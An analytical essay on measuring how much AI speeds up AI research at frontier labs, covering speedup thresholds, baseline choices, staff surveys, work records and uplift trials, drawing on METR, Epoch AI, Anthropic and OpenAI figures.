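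Measured speedups also lag because of how they are calculated. Anterola and colleagues note that the gain from one model to the next occurred before the new model could help with research. If the new model is a better researcher, the laboratory is probably already moving faster than it last measured.

But a rise is much harder to measure than a level, because it is the difference between two uncertain estimates. METR's interval of 1.5x to 2.8x clearly excludes 1x. If METR repeated the exercise with the same relative precision and independent errors, the second estimate would have to be about 1.55 times the first to show a clear increase, a rise from 1.9x to almost 3x. By then, a 3x threshold on the level would nearly be met anyway.

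Errors that two estimates share do less harm. If METR's baseline period was unusually slow, both multiples would be too high by the same factor, and the ratio between them would still be right. But the ratio is only reliable if the methods and data also stay the same, and in practice they change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi recalls that Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's study, gave a speedup of at least 1.5x. The report on Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7x, and METR then found 1.9x. METR's figure was higher than the Haiku report's because it included newer, unreleased models, so reading the sequence as a rate of increase would mistake better information for faster progress.

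A rate trigger can also fail when the measurements are perfect. If a speedup rises from 1.02x to 1.08x, the part above 1 doubles twice, but hardly anyone would need to act on it. Conversely, a laboratory that held steady at 3x would never set off the trigger, although it would gain two extra years of progress every year.

Laboratories can forecast the effect of larger training runs, as Davidson suggests, without comparing past speedups. If a laboratory predicted that one run would bring 3x software progress and a run ten times larger would bring 5x, regulators could set safety standards for each amount of compute before anyone used it. Such forecasts may be wrong, but they can identify a sudden jump that would not appear in any trend.

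### Combining a low level with a fast rise

A low multiple can justify preparation if it is rising quickly. Suppose a planner wants L months' notice before coding uplift reaches K, and (uplift − 1) doubles every D months. Working backwards, the warning has to come at

k = 1 + (K − 1) / 2^(L/D)

If the doubling time is five months, the warning level that gives two years' notice before 10x is about 1.3x. For a measure that takes two months, such as arranging an audit, it is about 7.8x. The same speedup can therefore be too late for one response and too early for another.

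However, the formula is very sensitive to the doubling time. With a doubling time of three and a half months, the two-year warning level falls to 1.08x, which would be very hard to distinguish from no speedup. With ten months, it rises to 2.7x. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi makes the same point about forecasts, that small changes in how fast things accelerate can greatly change when events happen. A rule would be more robust if it depended only on whether the speedup was clearly rising, not on the exact doubling time.

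Anthropic's threshold combines the two ideas by pairing a doubling with a judgment about whether the trend would bring even greater acceleration. METR considered the second part by looking for obstacles instead of comparing two multiples. It found no evidence of major limits from algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding, and its view of these limits had changed several times during the study. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A combined rule can thus depend heavily on a judgment about the future, even when outsiders have unusual access.

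A workable combination of rules might require a report to the government when aggregate progress has averaged 1.5x for a year and AI's contribution is clearly growing. It could also require an audit when a laboratory gains an extra year of progress within any 18 months, even if its pace is no longer rising. The second rule would cover a laboratory that stays at 3x.

Requiring two conditions reduces false alarms only if the evidence for each is separate. If both use the latest speedup estimate, one overestimate can satisfy both. Evidence of a rise could instead come from tests of research skill. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of research decisions in which Mythos Preview beat humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025. Surveys are a weaker second source. METR criticised one Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and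 framing.

Davidson's second warning sign, the test of ten research tasks, keeps the evidence separate in this way. If a model passed but the laboratory believed the model could not speed up progress much, the laboratory would pause development while a few employees tried the model in a randomised trial. If it then decided to continue, it would have to measure its pace of progress and reconsider the decision every month for six months.

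## The baseline, and whether small speedups differ from past tools

A laboratory that measures its pace every month has to choose a baseline to compare it with. From April 2024 to December 2025, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 15.5 points a year, according to an analysis by Epoch AI. Depending on the baseline, this aggregate progress across all developers amounts to a speedup of 1.85x, 1.5x, 1.1x or none.

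### One pace, several multiples

Epoch AI fitted the record scores with two straight lines that meet on 8 April 2024. The first rises by 8.3 points a year and the second by 15.5. The table applies these slopes to the baseline periods in published thresholds. The scores begin in December 2021, so the first two rows cover only the later part of their periods.

| Baseline | Pace in that period (points a year) | Multiple for 15.5 points a year | Pace needed for 2x (points a year) |
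|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2023 | 8.3 | 1.85x | 16.7 |
| 2018 to 2024 | 10.0 | 1.5x | 20.1 |
| 2024 alone | 13.6 | 1.1x | 27.1 |

OpenAI measures its fivefold pace against 2024. Progress accelerated in April of that year, so most of 2024 was already at the faster pace. On these figures, five times the 2024 pace would be about 68 points a year, or eight times the pace before April 2024. Moving the baseline by a year or two can change a threshold more than changing the multiple does.

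A company cannot quietly revise a baseline set by a fixed past period, but the pace of progress in that period is an estimate. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the earlier pace runs from 6 to 11 points a year. Its interval for GPT-4's score runs from 114.6 to 132.7, a width of about 18 points, or more than two years of progress at the earlier pace.

When the baseline is short, the estimated speedup is especially sensitive to the choice of endpoints. OpenAI's models gained about 17.5 points a year from GPT-4o to GPT-5. If OpenAI's baseline runs from InstructGPT (January 2022) to GPT-4o, that rate is a 1.7x speedup in aggregate progress. If the baseline starts seven weeks later with GPT-3.5, which scored 14 points higher than InstructGPT, the speedup is 3.9x. Fitting a line through all the models would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

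METR faced a similar doubt about Anthropic, where its estimate of aggregate progress falls from 1.9x to 1.4x when the analysis includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the speedup an artefact. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, and the 1.4x figure may then be the less reliable one.

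A rolling baseline, such as the pace of the previous year, avoids old and sparse data, but it can hide a steady acceleration. Suppose a laboratory gains 10 points in its first year and its pace then rises by 25% every year.

| Year | Points gained | Against year 1 | Against the previous year | Against the average of the previous three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1x | | |
| 2 | 12.5 | 1.25x | 1.25x | |
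| 3 | 15.6 | 1.56x | 1.25x | |
| 4 | 19.5 | 1.95x | 1.25x | 1.54x |
| 5 | 24.4 | 2.44x | 1.25x | 1.54x |
| 6 | 30.5 | 3.05x | 1.25x | 1.54x |

By the end of year 6, the laboratory has gained more than five extra years of progress at its original pace, but a 2x rule with either rolling baseline has never triggered. The pace would have to double every year to trigger the rule with the one-year baseline, or rise by about 45% every year with the three-year baseline. Statistical searches for a trend break can also miss gradual change. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method for detecting accelerations looks for a single breakpoint, while real accelerations may be more continuous.

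The best baseline for a threshold on automated research is an estimate of progress without AI, but nobody can observe that pace directly. Using it can also give a different multiple from a comparison with the past. According to Infobae, METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic's aggregate progress would have reached about 1.18x its past pace without AI, instead of 1.9x, and the company's speedup over the no-AI baseline is 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6x.

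On these figures, Anthropic is close to double its own past pace but well short of double the pace it would have without AI, and its policy requires both. But the inputs are rough. At the upper end of METR's interval, 2.8x, the same split gives about 2.1x. If AI tools already helped in the baseline period, the pace without AI would be lower and the multiple higher.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI estimates a large speedup in aggregate progress, 1.85x, from a time when AI did little of the research. The evidence for a speedup is fairly good. Two lines fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of 2,000 random resamples of the dataset, depending on the criterion. The size of the speedup is less certain, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 3.1x, and the break could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024.

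That analysis did not test whether progress had accelerated smoothly rather than at a break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, by how well each predicted later models. Three of four measures had accelerated: the ECI, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and another for all other models. Reasoning models jumped once and then followed a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models.

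The record scores of models without reasoning support this explanation. On Epoch AI's list, they rose from 128.8 in May 2024 to 135.8 in February 2025, or about 9.5 points a year, which is not much faster than the frontier before April 2024. Reasoning models gained about 16 points a year from o1-preview to Gemini 3 Pro. The data for models without reasoning covers only nine months, but it suggests that their progress hardly accelerated.

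It is less clear which part of the change mattered. At about the same time, laboratories began to use more reinforcement learning (which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts), spend more compute on each answer, and have models write out their reasoning. Epoch AI cannot separate their effects. Training compute had already been growing 4–5x a year for more than a decade, so its steady growth does not explain a break, but a shift of compute to reinforcement learning and longer answers could.

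The gains may also be narrow. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it could have missed an acceleration.

A 2x rule on the observed rate would narrowly not have taken effect, because the central estimate of progress was 15.5 points a year (1.85x the baseline) and the rule would have required 16.7. The interval around that estimate reached 3.1x, so this result was partly luck. A 2x rule on algorithmic progress would have been met if algorithms normally supply half of aggregate progress and compute stayed on trend, since 1.85x aggregate progress would then mean 2.7x algorithmic progress. By December 2025 this rate had lasted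 20 months, and Davidson's pause rule requires 2x for 18 months.

Davidson's rule applies to one laboratory, and the conversion credits algorithms with gains that came from using more compute to produce answers. Even so, the main protection against a mistaken pause would have been his condition that AI be a plausible cause. AI was not a likely cause. In METR's 2025 trial (abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*), early-2025 AI tools made experienced programmers slower. The alarm would have been false only as a warning about automated research. The additional capabilities were real, so anyone worried about adaptation lag would have been right to take notice.

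The same explanation might apply to Anthropic's speedup. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's LessWrong thread still active in November 2026, points out that the frontier's 2024 acceleration was an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's public models showed no acceleration until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Each company therefore sped up once, so it would be wrong to multiply 1.85x by METR's 1.9x and conclude that the frontier now moves 3.5 times as fast as before 2024. Nostalgebraist asks whether METR simply measured the gains from reinforcement learning arriving later at Anthropic.

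The Indian Express reports that METR accepts that the speedup in late 2025 had other causes, but thinks AI's growing contribution now explains most of the speedup. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't properly check this judgment. According to thezvi, the public models alone fit a single step up at Claude Mythos, and the acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. But the unreleased models show only that progress is faster, which would be expected whether the main cause was AI or something else.

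Adding companies' figures together can also show an acceleration that none of them experienced. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025. OpenAI had been growing at 3–4x a year and Anthropic at 10x, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased.

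### Comparison with the fastest earlier progress

Anthropic's second comparison is with its fastest extended progress before AI contributed significantly. This helps when the baseline years were unusually slow, because a return to an earlier pace would not count as a speedup. It would also prevent a second burst like that of 2024 from triggering the rule. The first burst would still have triggered it, because no earlier period had been as fast, and only a test of whether AI caused the speedup could have prevented that.

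The disadvantage is that every burst of progress permanently raises the threshold. If the frontier's best pace without significant AI help is now 15.5 points a year, a doubling means reaching 31 points a year, or 3.7 times the pace before April 2024. An AI-driven rise to 25 points a year would not count, although it would be three times the old pace. This makes the baseline a poor choice for anyone concerned with adaptation lag, because regulators and defenders did not start adapting twice as fast when progress sped up in 2024.

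Anthropic also has some choice over which earlier period to use for the comparison. It requires the period to span at least three model generations but sets no minimum length. On Epoch AI's scores, Anthropic's public models gained about 13.4 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. They gained 17 points a year from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, through its October 2024 update, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That period lasted only eight months, and it spans three generations only if the update counts as a generation.

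If that stretch were the baseline, METR's 1.9x for aggregate progress would shrink to about 1.5x. Anthropic's internal scores would give somewhat different figures. Anthropic also judges which periods were free of "significant" AI contributions. If it treated the acceleration of late 2025 as mostly ordinary progress, the baseline would rise again.

### Whether 1.5x is anything new

Sceptics of a low threshold point out that researchers' tools have always been improving. Compilers and high-level languages freed programmers from writing machine instructions. Deep learning frameworks automatically calculate how to adjust a model's parameters, which researchers once had to work out by hand. Faster chips let researchers run the same experiment in less time. These gains are hard to express as multiples because, for example, nobody has done modern AI research without a compiler for comparison.

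For a threshold, it matters more whether the baseline already includes past tools. Compilers and high-level languages are decades older than any of the proposed baseline periods, so those periods all include their full effect. The main deep learning frameworks appeared in the mid-2010s and were in wide use for most of 2018 to 2024. Chips improved throughout, and better chips and higher spending together produced the growth in training compute. A steady supply of such tools helped produce the normal pace, so counting them again as a speedup would be a mistake.

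Early coding assistants are a borderline case because they spread in the early 2020s, near the end of most baselines. Their measured benefit was modest at best. In METR's trial, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks and took 19% longer when they could use AI, working at about 0.84x their normal speed. In Demirer and colleagues' much larger sample, which also included later and stronger tools, finished releases rose only 1.3x. A baseline that runs through 2024 therefore probably includes little help from AI.

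The sceptics are right if 1.5x refers to researcher productivity. Using the earlier conversions, that speeds up algorithmic progress by about 1.2x and aggregate progress by about 1.1x, which is small compared with the unassisted acceleration of 2024. If a laboratory's research input normally doubles every year, ordinary hiring and chip purchases increase it by 1.5x in about seven months. A 1.5x speedup in aggregate progress is much larger, and would require researchers to be about four times as productive. But progress at the frontier sped up by more than 1.5x in 2024 without AI doing the research.

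Earlier tools also helped build their successors. Engineers use computers to design faster chips and old compilers to build new ones, and those feedback loops have run for decades within the normal pace of progress. AI's loop is faster, with new models every few months, and it can extend to more of the research process. A better model may take over some of the choice of experiments, which a better compiler leaves to the researcher. The usual argument that AI tools are different because better AI makes better tools is therefore a prediction about the next gains, and a single measurement of a 1.5x speedup cannot confirm it.

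### Telling a one-time gain from a growing one

A one-time gain fades because the faster pace uses up easy ideas, but a gain that keeps growing can sustain the pace. The difference should eventually show up in the capability trend, but slowly. Suppose research input normally doubles every year, algorithmic progress is proportional to research input, and algorithms supply half of a total pace of 15.5 ECI points a year. The table shows how many points a laboratory gains beyond its trend if AI raises research input by 1.5x once, and if AI keeps improving enough to hold algorithmic progress at 1.5x its normal pace.

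| Time since the speedup began | One-time gain | Algorithmic progress held at 1.5x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 points | 3.9 points |
| 2 years | 3.6 points | 7.7 points |
| 3 years | 4.1 points | 11.6 points |

After a year, the two cases differ by less than 1.5 points. Epoch AI's intervals for the leading models of late 2025 are mostly between 3 and 8 points wide, so the index could not separate the cases until the second or third year. Even then, a lasting rise in the slope would not prove that AI caused it, as the example of reasoning models shows.

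Comparing successive models directly would be quicker and would not require anyone to work without AI. A laboratory could keep last year's model available and randomly assign research tasks to it or to the current one. The gain has probably levelled off if researchers finish no sooner with the newer model, and it is growing if each new model saves additional time on the same kinds of tasks.

The laboratory could also check whether AI is spreading to new kinds of work. In the earlier example, AI that speeds up only coding cannot raise researcher productivity above 1.67x. If the multiple stalls just below that level while models keep improving, that would suggest AI is a conventional tool with a limited use. A multiple well above 1.67x would mean that AI has begun to speed up the choice or interpretation of experiments.

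The available evidence weakly suggests that the gain at Anthropic is growing. Staff members' estimates of their own productivity have risen, but METR's judgment that AI's contribution is growing deserves more weight.

### A poor alarm and a good time to measure

A 1.5x speedup is too ordinary to serve as an alarm. A 1.5x gain in researcher productivity makes little difference to AI capabilities, and a threshold of 1.5x in aggregate progress would have halted frontier development after April 2024 because of a new training method. A company could reasonably refuse to interrupt its work because of a 1.5x speedup alone.

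The case for acting at 1.5x is that speedups are already getting harder to measure. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 10 of its original developers and 47 new ones, and paid them $50 an hour. As coding agents spread, METR (2026) found it harder to recruit and keep people for a study in which they had to do some tasks without AI. If a laboratory waits until 3x, hardly anyone may be willing to work without AI, or those who are willing may be unrepresentative.

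Forecasts are a poor substitute for a recorded baseline. According to thezvi, METR's team did not expect to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Keeping old models, sets of research tasks and records of past progress takes little effort, and much of that evidence would be difficult to recreate later.

For these reasons, a 1.5x speedup justifies measurement and record-keeping but not a pause. Anthropic has probably passed 1.5x in aggregate progress, while other developers may still be below it. Those developers would do better to start measuring now, because without a recorded baseline they could not tell when they had reached 1.5x.

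## Estimating the speedup from surveys and work records

The easiest way to start measuring is to ask researchers how much AI helps them. Surveys can cover unreleased models and kinds of work for which no test exists. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and recommends that AI companies run similar surveys, though it doubts that people can answer accurately. The answers are researcher productivity multiples, so a company has to convert them before comparing them with a threshold for algorithmic or aggregate progress.

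### How answers become a multiple

Suppose five researchers say that AI makes them 1.2x, 1.5x, 2x, 3x and 10x as productive. The median answer is 2x, the geometric mean (the fifth root of their product) is 2.6x, and the arithmetic mean is 3.5x. These answers cross a threshold of 3x researcher productivity only if the company uses the arithmetic mean.

The arithmetic mean gives the change in total output if all five researchers would produce the same amount without AI and their output adds up. If each instead handles one of five consecutive stages of a project, and the stages would be equally long without AI, the project goes only 2.1x as fast, because the least accelerated stages take up most of the time. The geometric mean makes sense if people misjudge by a factor, so that they are as likely to answer double the true figure as half of it. The median does not depend on how extreme the highest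 answer is. If the fifth researcher had answered 5x, the median would still be 2x, but the arithmetic mean would fall to 2.5x. METR considers the choice of average less of a problem than the fact that nobody knows how individual answers translate into faster AI progress.

Who is surveyed matters as much as which average is used. If the company asked only the three people who benefit most, the median would be 3x and the arithmetic mean 5x. Respondents also need to know what to compare their work with. If AI makes someone 2x as productive as they would be with no AI, but last year's tools already made them 1.6x as productive, the gain over last year's tools is only 1.25x.

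The wording of the question can make an even larger difference. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a working week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's tasks would have taken 3.9 weeks, so a question about speed gives 3.9x. But the website may have been worth little, and without AI nobody would have built it, so a question about the value of the week's work might give barely more than 1x.

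Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from an AI safety research group, lists several things that a "4x" could mean:

- AI helps as much as having every employee do everything four times as fast without AI.
- AI helps as much as having four times as many similar employees without AI.
- Last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI.

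The first is worth much more than the second because extra people partly duplicate each other's work. The third describes the website builder, whose employer may have gained almost nothing.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

The table includes staff estimates that Anthropic published in its system cards, which describe how the company tested each new model. It also includes an August 2025 survey, summarised in The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, and the informal polls from October 2026. All the multiples are for researcher or engineer productivity.

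| Date and model | Who answered | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, Claude in general | 132 engineers and researchers | About 1.5x |
| November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 staff, mostly heavy users | Median 2x, mean 3.2x |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff from a wider range of roles | Median 2x, mean 2.5x |
| April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview | Technical staff | Geometric mean about 4x |
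| October 2026, most capable internal model | Users of the model, in informal polls | Around 12x |

For the Opus 4.5 survey, Anthropic recruited mainly from the 30 staff who used its coding tool most. Participants spent more than two hours testing the model on their own research tasks before estimating their productivity gain. Anthropic had decided to rule out dangerous research ability if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could fully automate a junior researcher's job and the median productivity boost was below 3x. The median was 2x, which was below the threshold, but the arithmetic mean was 3.2x, which would have exceeded it.

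Anthropic chose to survey a broader group for Opus 4.6, including staff who maintain infrastructure. Answers ranged from 1.3x to 8x, and the mean fell to 2.5x even though the new model did better on the company's own research tests. The drop probably reflects the change of sample, but a regulator who read the two surveys as a trend would have concluded that AI was becoming less useful.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked technical staff to compare their productivity with and without AI assistance. METR describes this survey as a 130-person Slack poll. Redwood Research complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about how it ran the poll, which makes the poll's 4x figure hard to interpret. Redwood's own guess for that period, which it calls low-confidence, is that AI helped as much as if all staff worked about 1.55x as fast.

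Anthropic wrote that it took the 4x productivity gain seriously, but that aggregate progress was still less than 2x as fast because compute also limits research. It estimated that reaching 2x through productivity alone would take a gain of about 40x. If algorithms supply half of aggregate progress, this implies that the speed of algorithmic progress grows roughly as the 0.3 power of researcher productivity. A 4x productivity gain would then make aggregate progress only about 1.25x as fast.

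Redwood Research uses a power of 0.55 and attributes two-thirds of progress to algorithms. With those figures, 4x productivity gives about 1.75x aggregate progress, and 5.3x productivity doubles it. The 12x from October would convert to about 1.5x aggregate progress using the conversion implied by Anthropic's estimate, and to 2.9x using Redwood's. So even with a perfectly accurate survey, we couldn't tell whether a company had crossed a 2x threshold for aggregate progress.

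Anthropic also followed up on claims by some staff, in the first weeks of internal use, that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions. Each contribution was real but smaller than first thought, or different in kind. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified. Such reviews are slow, and this one checked only positive claims, so it could not find contributions that staff had overlooked. But unlike a productivity estimate, it can show what the AI did.

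### METR's review of the February risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) used the 16-person survey for a different purpose. It argued that the risk from automated research was very low because Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. The survey became the main evidence because the model had scored at or near the maximum on most of the company's automated tests.

The key question was whether Anthropic could turn the model into a "drop-in replacement" for such a researcher within three months by improving the tools around it. At first, 11 people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the five people in the last two groups and concluded that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that no participant believed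 the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, released in May, disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The accurate result was fifteen negative answers and one missing answer. METR's original review treated it as a significant issue that the missing answer had been counted as negative, but METR dropped the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

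The answer options were a bigger problem than the miscount. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50% chance", so fifteen people who each put the chance at 45% would all have chosen it. Such answers cannot support a conclusion that the risk is very low.

The follow-up conversations could also bias the result. If misunderstandings made some answers too high and others too low, correcting only the alarming answers would make the model look less capable. METR considered this a minor issue and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. METR also criticised the survey's framing. Anthropic told respondents at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

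METR rated the small sample as another minor issue. Even if Anthropic had picked 16 people at random and none had thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, up to 17% of all its technical staff might still have thought so, at 95% confidence. Anthropic also asked about replacement rather than how much the model sped up work.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested low risk, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. This kind of reassurance is not available for a model that a company uses only internally, and an AI research speedup would appear first in internal use.

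METR recommended that future surveys include an answer option such as "<1% chance" or let people enter any percentage. It also asked for a larger sample, neutral wording, and a description of how long respondents had used the model and what access they had. It suggested that Anthropic also report earlier warning signs, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency and in spending on different research inputs.

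Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but did not, and it made no redactions. METR wants to limit the company's power to redact in future. The next risk report, in August, covered events only up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review. METR's review of the August report appeared in November. At the growth rates that staff surveys suggest, a gap of almost four months is long enough for an estimate to become badly outdated.

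### A more careful survey outside the companies

METR surveyed 349 workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students, and tried to separate value from speed. It measured value by asking how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

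The median answers to the three value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x, while the median for speed was 3x. The "months" and "fraction" questions should have given about the same multiple but did not, which suggests that many people cannot reliably estimate this quantity. On one version of the question, the median estimates were 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and the median prediction for March 2027 was 2.5x.

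Surveys tend to show larger gains than experiments. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers overestimated their time savings by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own employees, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group in the new survey. METR leans towards thinking this knowledge made them more accurate, but they may also have overcorrected, or AI may be less useful for their work.

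METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least 10x on two or more value questions. It could inspect public output from two and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others. A fifth seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought the gain was better described as speed or quantity than as value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two. A few such answers can substantially raise an arithmetic mean, so a threshold based on that mean would depend on the least credible responses.

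The survey is larger and more careful than most surveys by AI companies, but its sample is not representative. Respondents came partly from METR's own professional networks, and only about 2% of the people emailed took part. Those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. Most respondents worked outside the leading laboratories and had no access to unreleased models.

METR and Redwood Research disagree about whom a company should survey. METR would prioritise managers and staff who study productivity, because they are closer to decisions about what AI tools are worth. Redwood Research would choose employees who understand the different definitions and have thought about AI forecasting, even if they are not representative. Managers are better placed to see the effect on the whole laboratory, which is the quantity that matters, although typical employees know their own work best.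 A company could ask both groups and publish the results separately. Redwood would also prefer an outside organisation to run the survey in the same way at every company, which would prevent the changes in sample and averaging method that make Anthropic's results hard to compare.

### What work records can and cannot show

Work records do not depend on how productive people feel. A researcher at METR (2026) used transcripts of coding sessions to estimate that AI gave seven technical staff time savings of 1.5x to 13x in January 2026, but only on the tasks for which they used AI. The researcher treats these figures as a soft upper bound and thinks the true productivity gain was substantially lower, since staff may choose tasks that suit AI.

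The share of code that AI writes is easier to collect, but it is a poor measure of speed unless the company also records how long people spend on the AI's code. Suppose AI writes 80% of the code, as it does at Anthropic, and people would otherwise have written the same code by hand. Coding would be 5x as fast if supervising the AI took no time, 1.7x as fast if each AI-written line took half as long to specify and check as to write by hand, and no faster if it took just as long. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* cites a company figure that AI generates half of new code at Google. On the same assumptions, coding there would be only twice as fast even if supervision took no time.

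Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring research. On that index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026. If people did as much work as before and Claude's work was added to theirs, the total would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times what it was before. If Claude only took over work that people would otherwise have done, and they did no other work in the time saved, the total would not change. Neither figure includes Claude's help with the other 74%, and the work Claude leads may be less valuable than the rest.

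The same calculation becomes unstable as the share rises. If AI-led work comes on top of unchanged human work, a share of 90% means 10x as much work and a share of 95% means 20x. A small disagreement about which projects Claude "leads" would then move the result across a threshold.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, counting every eight hours of AI agent running time as one agent-workday. The figure measures running time, not output, although Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) describes it as three days of research output. OpenAI would have 4.1x the labour if an agent-workday were worth as much as a human workday, and 1.3x if it were worth a tenth as much. Either multiple would be equivalent to hiring more people, not to making existing staff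 faster. The figure can even fall as agents get faster, because finishing the same tasks in half the time would reduce it to 1.55.

OpenAI published other records that help estimate how much a day of an agent's work is worth. Over the preceding six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. The number of experiments per active experimenter, which comes closer to measuring research progress, reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly. The company expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these figures.

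AI use also varied widely between researchers. At customer prices, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. So a survey of the heaviest users, such as Anthropic's for Opus 4.5, is weak evidence about a typical researcher.

### Checking the survey against the records

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that companies track several measures together, because each can compensate for weaknesses in the others. The table lists the three measures that companies already publish, followed by four of the measures the paper proposes.

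| Record | Why it is not a speedup | What it adds to an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Leaves out checking time and the code's value | A rough limit on the coding speedup |
| Share of research that AI leads | Depends on how raters classify and weigh projects | Whether AI is moving beyond coding |
| Agent-workdays | Counts running time, not results | How quickly use is growing |
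| How researchers spend their time | Counts hours, not output | How much of the work AI could speed up |
| Number of researchers | Covers only human labour | How much of the progress may come from hiring |
| How the company divides its compute | Covers only one input | Whether experiments are short of chips |
| Share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips | Also changes with prices and budgets | Whether machines are replacing human labour |

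The paper rates the last three as relatively easy for companies to collect. Time records take more effort, so it suggests that outside organisations provide the tracking software. It also proposes that governments receive some figures confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide the fact that a single laboratory had crossed a threshold.

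Time records would be especially useful for checking staff surveys. By Amdahl's law, nobody can become 4x as productive at their old mix of tasks unless AI speeds up at least 75% of the work, and 12x requires about 92%. Suppose records from before AI show that researchers spent 40% of their time coding, 20% monitoring experiments and 40% on everything else. If AI has made coding 3x as fast and monitoring 2x as fast, the researchers are 1.6x as productive. If they nevertheless report 4x, the company can investigate whether they are exaggerating, counting low-value extra work, or getting unrecorded help with the other 40%.

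A survey could therefore trigger an investigation even though it is too unreliable to trigger a pause. Under the square-root conversion, 4x researcher productivity corresponds to 2x algorithmic progress, the speed at which Davidson thinks a laboratory should pause. A company could commit to examining its work records whenever the geometric mean on a value question exceeded 4x. It would have to fix the wording, the sample and the method of averaging before anyone answered, because changing any of them could move the result across the threshold.

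## Experiments and the speedups they can detect

In an *uplift study*, people do some of their work without AI to measure how long it takes, which surveys and work records don't show. The result is a task speedup, meaning how many times faster people finish a given task with AI than without it. A task speedup is an even less direct measure of AI progress than a researcher productivity multiple, because it doesn't account for which tasks people choose to do or what the results are worth.

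### How a trial produces a multiple

METR's 2025 trial of experienced open-source developers shows how the method works (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Developers listed real bug fixes and new features for their own projects, splitting anything that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. If they had known the outcome beforehand, they could have chosen their easiest tasks to do without AI. They recorded their screens as they worked and reported how long each task took, including changes made after code review.

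Analysts compare the times on a logarithmic scale because tasks differ so much in length. If AI halves the time needed for a 10-minute task and a 10-hour task, it saves 5 minutes on one and 5 hours on the other, so the long task would dominate a comparison in minutes. On a log scale, both times fall by the same amount, ln 2, or about 0.69. Analysts average the log times separately for tasks done with and without AI, then convert the difference between the averages back into a ratio, so a difference of 0.69 becomes a 2x speedup.

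The result is a geometric mean of the task speedups. As with survey answers, it can be higher than the speedup in total working time, so anyone setting a threshold based on task speedups would have to specify which of the two measures to use.

### How many tasks a trial needs

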